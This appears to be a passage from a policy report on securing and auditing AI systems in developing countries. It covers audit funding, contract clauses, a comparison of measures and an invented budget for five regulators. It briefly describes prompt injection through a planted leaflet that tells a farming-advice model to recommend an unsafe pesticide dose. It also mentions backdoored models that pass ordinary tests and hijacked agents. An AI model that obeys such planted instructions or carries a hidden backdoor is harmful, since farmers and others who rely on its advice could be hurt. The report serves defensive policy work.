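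*Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) describes how assessors hold a scoping call with the project team, go through the system in a longer session, and write a report on risks and remedies. A second set of guidelines covers statistical tests of the data and the model. *Ethical crash test for AI*, an article from the German development ministry (BMZ), compares the assessment to a crash test for cars. That comparison is generous, because the method relies so heavily on discussion with the developers. The guide states that an assessment is not an audit and cannot replace one. Its first version had been tried on seven projects, and it was not yet known how well it suited generative AI. An updated edition has separate guidance for language models.

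Most of the systems were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. The assessors recommended that the Ugandan coffee tool's training data have a better balance of men and women, and that farmers' identities be removed before any public release.

The most useful security finding is that a system giving farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar had no structured defences against prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions that agent hijacking relies on. There was also no plan for incidents involving the AI. The system searches documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The team had worked hard on accuracy, though. It checked answers against prepared questions, measured the quality of the searches and had people review sensitive topics.

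If someone slipped a leaflet into the collection with a hidden instruction for the model to recommend three times the safe dose of a pesticide, the team's accuracy checks might not detect it. Their prepared questions might not cover that pesticide, so the results could still be excellent. Once farmers began to complain, someone would have to find the leaflet, remove it and warn everyone who had received the advice. One question in the assessment was which of the several organisations supplying the data, the model and the service would be responsible for this work.

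Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that defences were missing but do not report an attack on the system, so it is not certain that an attacker could get through. Still, a light assessment was enough to find two gaps that the developers could start to close at once. They had little to gain by doing so, because a team that follows every recommendation gets no certificate, no advantage in public purchasing and no better access to funding.

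### Whether money or skills come first

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of audits is fundamentally a funding problem. They accept that skilled auditors are scarce, but say people will train for the work once somebody requires audits and pays for them. Every audit and assessment Eticas has done in these regions happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme decided to pay for it, not because a law or a standing condition on funds required it.

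Dias found shortages of skilled people and equipment, so money alone may not be enough. Even with a grant, a Kiswahili speaker would need more than a few months to become an experienced security tester.

However, some of her evidence supports Eticas. One interviewee told her that the companies in developing countries that pay for such checks mostly have foreign clients, and that rules such as the EU's AI Act drive their interest. She also describes a 2025 pilot in Singapore that paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 testing firms from nine places. Testers can evidently be found when somebody organises the work, at least in a rich, well-connected city.

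Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development. If funders set aside 2% of that for audits, and each audit took six person-weeks and cost $30,000, they could pay for about 230 to 400 audits a year. This would take 33 to 57 full-time auditors, each working 42 weeks a year. The calculation is rough and the price is assumed, but the money and the number of auditors both look manageable for the regions as a whole.

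It is difficult to spread those people across dozens of countries and languages. A firm with four auditors would need 28 audits a year to keep them busy, which is more than the published total for all these regions in a decade. A grant for a single audit will therefore bring in a foreign firm that leaves when it has finished. Steady demand over several years might create a local firm.

Eticas is probably right that funding has to come first, because people can't build careers as auditors if no one pays for audits. Its record is weaker evidence for security testing, though, since its full audits required skills in statistics and interviewing rather than in breaking into networks. Funders could pay for training while creating demand for audits. An Inter-American Development Bank project document describes a programme that supports tools, certification and training for responsible AI.

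Money also cannot make an institution act on a report. The review likewise calls state capacity the "binding constraint" on many systems. A report on a weak chatbot is of little use if the ministry has nobody to fix the chatbot, just as a landslide warning is of little use if no official can take it to the village.

### Conditions in a grant or purchase

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their money, pay for it from the project budget, and secure the right to publish before anyone knows the results. They say the same terms would work in a loan or a government purchase. For security, a contract could contain four conditions:

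| Condition | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Access | An auditor chosen by the payer gets a working copy with invented data, the logs and an up-to-date bill of materials |
| Testing | The auditor tries to subvert the system in the languages its users speak, before launch and after every important change |
| Publication | The payer publishes a summary within 90 days but holds back details of any weakness until the supplier has fixed it |
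| Incident notice | The supplier tells the deployer and the regulator about a serious failure or attack within 72 hours, and names the affected version |

The supplier should not choose the auditor, since it could then pick a lenient one. A ministry writing the access and publication clauses can draw on the Inter-American Development Bank's *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*, which has chapters on how to give data to an auditor and who should see the results.

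A payer can also enforce fixes by withholding payment, which a regulator cannot do. Suppose the health ministry in country D buys an assistant for $400,000. It reserves $20,000 for a security test and withholds another $40,000 until the supplier has fixed what the test finds. If the supplier refuses, the ministry keeps the $40,000 without going to court. A regulator that fines a foreign firm may never collect the fine.

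The ministry loses this advantage once it has paid in full, so it should spread some of the payments over the life of the contract. A large supplier may also refuse special terms for one small customer. A development bank that finances similar systems in ten countries has a better chance of getting them.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that requires independent evaluation of AI systems, and they note that the World Bank's environmental and social framework does not mention AI. The IDB, which paid for the Robot Laura audit, later wrote that audits should be a requirement for systems that directly affect people's well-being, but that statement does not itself make audits a condition of its loans.

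Chile may have come closest. According to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*, GobLab launched a project on ethical algorithms in 2020, sought funding from the IDB's innovation laboratory and began with public procurement. GobLab's later assessments of government models show that public bodies will cooperate with outsiders, but do not show that their purchase contracts require it.

The clearest working examples are from other fields. The Equator Principles, which a group of banks adopted in 2003, require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of their projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit these rules with helping to create a new profession of assessors in developing countries. In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring clinical trials to be registered as a condition of publication, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years.

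An audit requirement achieves much less without enforcement. New York City requires employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools, but research that the review cites found that fewer than 5% of covered employers had done so. A grant condition would probably fail in the same way if the funder kept paying a project that ignored it.

Even well-enforced conditions apply only to systems that somebody buys or funds on those terms. They don't cover a free chatbot on a nurse's phone, a tool a private bank pays for itself, or a model a ministry technician downloads. Nor do they cover systems the state has already paid for, until the contract comes up for renewal. For the labour ministry's chatbot, a clause could bind the host of "CivicChat 8B", but not the student who fine-tuned the model or the volunteers who compressed it, because they have no contract with anyone.

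## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every measure in the nine cases leaves some systems or risks uncovered, and the gaps fall in different places:

| Measure | Where it acts | Risk it reduces | Staff and equipment | Whose cooperation it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe formats and a mirror | Between the hub and the deployer | Malicious code in model files and packages | A part-time technician and a server | Ministries, which must download from the mirror | Backdoors in the weights; files on a foreign host |
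| Signed files | Each handover from developer to deployer | Swapped or altered files | Half an hour per version on an ordinary computer | Whoever publishes each version | A dishonest or careless signer |
| Limits on permissions | The running system | Theft and damage after hijacking or a triggered backdoor | Network and database staff | The integrator and the deployer | Harmful answers; misuse of data by the host |
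| Foreign test reports | The choice of a base model | Known weaknesses | An official for two or three days per model | Nobody's, once the report is public | Later changes; local languages; untested models |
| Shared testing | A base model, or a product sold in several countries | Weaknesses in local languages | Reviewers for each language and rented graphics cards | Partner countries, and the supplier of a closed product | Altered copies; products nobody submits |
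| Questions to suppliers | The company behind a product | Unlawful handling of data | An official for about a day per system | A supplier that wants to stay in the market | False answers; flaws the supplier does not know about |
| Bans | Access to a named service | Data reaching one particular company | A lawyer and a network technician | Administrators, staff and sometimes app stores | The same weights under another name; personal phones |
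| Registers with self-declaration | Around the launch of a system | Systems the state does not know about | 20 minutes per notice, plus inspectors | Suppliers and deployers | Unreported systems; consistent lies |
| Conditions in grants and purchases | Before the final payment | Untested systems and faults nobody fixes | A procurement lawyer and a hired tester | The payer, and a supplier that wants the money | Free tools; private purchases; existing contracts |

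Most of these measures require someone to know which model a system runs. Limits on permissions are the main exception, because a technician can stop an assistant from sending email without knowing that it is based on Qwen.

No measure in the table reliably finds a well-hidden backdoor, and none stops a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on its own chips.

An office checks a shared file or reads a test report once per model, but it has to set permissions and question suppliers once per system. A country where 200 systems share 20 models therefore gains much more from checking models than a country where every ministry uses a different model.

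### What decides which measure fits

If a system has a known supplier, the state can question or register the supplier, withhold payment, or suspend the product. If the model came from a student known only by a user name, the state can check the model file and restrict what the system does, but it has to place any legal duty on the deployer.

Test results and signatures are most useful when a product stays the same, but many products change. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. One manager complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want", and others described suppliers switching on AI features in software that the operator had already approved. For products like these, limits on permissions and a contractual duty to announce changes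 are more useful than a test report on an earlier version.

A government can order its own ministries to use a mirror or fill in a form. To require the same of a private bank or hospital, it needs a law or a sector supervisor, though its example may have some influence. Australia's direction on DeepSeek binds only federal departments, but all 27 Australian operators, ten of them private companies, had blocked it following government advice. Those ten are closely regulated, however, and a small shop would be less likely to do the same.

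The cases also differ in who gets hurt. A bank has its own reasons to protect its secrets, so it may welcome a test for data leaks. It has less reason to worry about an applicant its software wrongly rejects or a stranger its hijacked agent attacks. Protecting these people takes liability, incident reports and inspections. The European Union's rules are weak on this point. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that, under the AI Act, the main duty of deployers of high-risk systems regarding misuse is to follow the system's instructions, and that they need not anticipate an attacker hijacking an agent for a new purpose.

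A state can inspect and punish a domestic company, but its power over a foreign one usually extends only to sales in the country. A foreign supplier may ignore a fine but still fix its product to receive the last tenth of the payment under a contract.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines controls at the point of use, where a system answers questions, and reaches similar conclusions. Of 20 such controls, 15 rely on technology that large providers already sell. The paper identifies seven that a national regulator could make central to its rules: usage records, customer identification, licensing, output filters, limits on where the model runs, limits on the number of requests, and an off-switch.

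Ansari rates 13 of the 20 controls as adequate against an unsophisticated user, but none as adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines. Separate filters and sandboxes can keep working after fine-tuning removes a model's own safeguards, unless the attacker also controls the platform. This supports enforcing permission limits in the network and the database. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, based on the documentation of four large American providers. A second rater reviewed seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

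Ansari argues that much of the world has effective regulatory power only at the deployment stage. This is nearly right for a country that trains no advanced models, although its ministries can also choose which model to start from.

### Five officials and 200 public systems

In another invented example, a smaller neighbour of country D has five technical officials, 200 AI systems in public bodies and an unknown number in private ones. A team of this size is realistic even for a rich city. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City budgeted six posts for a new office to assess its agencies' algorithmic tools and handle complaints.

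The officials ask two questions about each public system. Could a wrong answer seriously hurt someone? And can the system reach sensitive data or controls? The answers divide the 200 systems as follows:

| | Reaches sensitive data or controls | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer could do serious harm | 30, such as an assistant that can stop benefit payments | 20, such as a chatbot that advises on medicine doses |
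| A wrong answer would do little harm | 50, such as a search tool for personnel files | 100, such as a translator of press releases |

At 42 weeks of 40 hours, the five officials have 8,400 hours a year. They could spend them like this:

| Work in the first year | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| List and sort all public systems | 200 systems × 3 | 600 |
| Set up a mirror for 60 downloadable models, with checks on formats and signatures | 60 models × 4, then 8 a week for 45 weeks | 600 |
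| Question the suppliers of every system outside the group of 100 | 100 systems × 8 | 800 |
| Read foreign test reports | 15 base models × 20 | 300 |
| Limit permissions and test for hijacking where both answers are yes | 30 systems × 40 | 1,200 |
| Repeat that test after later changes | 90 changes × 8 | 720 |
| Limit permissions on the low-harm systems that reach sensitive data or controls | 50 systems × 16 | 800 |
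| Test answers in the local language and arrange human review for systems that give risky advice | 20 systems × 24 | 480 |
| Inspect a random sample of the group of 100 | 10 systems × 40 | 400 |
| Write contract clauses and help ministries use them | 80, then 40 contracts × 6 | 320 |
| Get sector supervisors to send the same form to private firms | One project | 200 |
| Handle incidents and warnings about vulnerabilities | Half of one official's year | 840 |
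| Total | | 7,260 |

This leaves a reserve of 1,140 hours for meetings, management and mistakes. The hours per task are assumptions, and if they are 16% too low, the whole reserve is gone. The reserve would be enough for four full audits of six person-weeks each, but a new office would be unwise to promise them. The table also leaves out the time of the ministries' own IT staff, who have to make most of the changes to permissions.

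The list has to come first because the other work depends on it. Officials should then turn to the 30 systems with both risks, without waiting for every supplier to reply. If time runs short, the office should cut the 800 hours of questions before it cuts the work on permissions, because a limit in the database still works when the supplier has lied.

The table omits bans because they take hardly any of the technical officials' time. A rule against putting confidential documents into public chatbots, for example, takes a lawyer a few days. Shared testing is missing because the office would first need to find partners, which could take most of the year. The office might start by asking its neighbours which products they use.

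By the end of the year, the officials would have examined 110 of the 200 systems to some degree and audited none. Several risks would remain:

- Any of the 200 systems could contain a backdoor that produces harmful answers.
- Ministries may have described some risky systems as harmless. If five of the 100 systems in the last group belong elsewhere, a random sample of ten has about a 42% chance of including at least one of them.
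- A supplier may replace a model without telling anyone.
- A foreign host may keep or misuse the questions it receives.
- Private systems outside supervised sectors stay unknown, as do free chatbots on officials' own phones.
- Attackers abroad can still use open-weight models against organisations in the country.

Many systems in the group of 100 may share one flawed model, so an official should also use the list to count how many systems run each model and move widely shared models up the queue.

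### Whether paper duties create false assurance

Registers, declarations and questionnaires may reassure officials without improving security. A minister who reads that all 200 systems are "registered" may assume that somebody has tested them and then refuse to pay for real tests.

New York City's experience supports this worry. Route Fifty reports that in August 2026 the state's Comptroller found the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, partly because it relied on the agencies to report them. Yet a few months earlier, the city's own register, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026), had reported a record number of agencies disclosing a record number of tools. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the register might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished setting requirements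 for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias, so even a complete list would have been little evidence that the tools were sound.

Officials checked declarations badly under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints. The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

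A form can also contain the wrong questions. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the auditing firm Eticas discusses the same law and warns that poorly chosen measurements push developers into compliance exercises that do not make their systems more robust. Ansari's comparison of output filters gives this some independent support. Amazon sells a filter that the customer configures, while OpenAI offers a free one that the customer's software has to call separately. A supplier could therefore truthfully declare that its platform has an output filter even if its product never uses it.

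Other evidence from the cases weakens the objection. Italy's regulator built most of its case against DeepSeek from the company's own statements. In Vietnam, a false declaration is itself a violation, which officials can prove from a bank's logs. Without those statements and declarations, neither regulator would have had much to check. Technical tests can also mislead. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly, so a ministry that ran only those tests would have been as wrong as one that relied on a form, though its evidence would have looked better.

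The objection therefore applies more strongly to treating a declaration as proof than to collecting one. A register could label each answer "declared" or "checked", give the date and the version, and remove the "checked" label when the version changes. The five officials should tell their minister that they examined 110 systems and audited none, rather than that they registered 200. They should also keep the 400 hours for random inspections as a deterrent.

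### Whether strict duties drive people to unregistered tools

Strict duties may also push people towards unregistered tools. A clerk with a deadline who has to wait three months for approval can use a free chatbot on a phone instead. Gomes makes a similar argument about restricting the release of weights, but here the person avoiding the rule is an ordinary employee.

Such use is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, more often through free public tools than employer-provided ones. The survey also found that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. These figures show how much a register of official systems would miss. They do not establish that strict rules caused the behaviour, since many employees might have used the same tools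 under looser rules.

The Australian interviews are more informative about cause, but the evidence is mixed. Managers at several operators feared that a ban would move use to personal devices, where they could no longer see it. In some organisations, people had begun using ChatGPT before there was any policy and carried on after an approved tool arrived. But the only one of the 27 operators that reported no unapproved use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. Interviews with managers cannot establish whether the blocking worked or staff had moved to their phones without the managers knowing.

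The best evidence on bans comes from Italy, which temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose. The recovery suggests many found a way around the block, although some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. The researchers later replaced this study with Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, so the exact size of the fall is best treated as provisional.

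A complete ban is also much harsher than a duty to register. The Italian programmers lost a tool they used every day, whereas a hospital would spend perhaps an hour naming its base model on a one-page form. The Vietnamese case suggests that firms are more likely to evade a register by understating their risk than by abandoning the official product. A bank that needs credit-scoring software connected to its accounts cannot easily replace it with a chatbot on an employee's phone.

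The objection is therefore convincing for general-purpose chatbots, which have free substitutes, but much less so for specialised systems that organisations buy. The five officials could put the heavy duties on the 30 systems with both risks, keep the form for everything else to one page, and send it to organisations rather than individual employees. For chatbots, they would do better to offer an approved tool before blocking the others. Several Australian operators did this, and their managers thought it reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

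The state also has to decide how to treat people who come forward late. Ansari draws on a proposal to borrow from aviation, where investigators learn more about failures because reporting is separate from blame. An office could likewise let ministries register unapproved tools without penalty for the first six months, while still punishing false statements. This might reveal tools that a strict deadline would keep hidden, though a ministry with something serious to conceal would probably stay silent.
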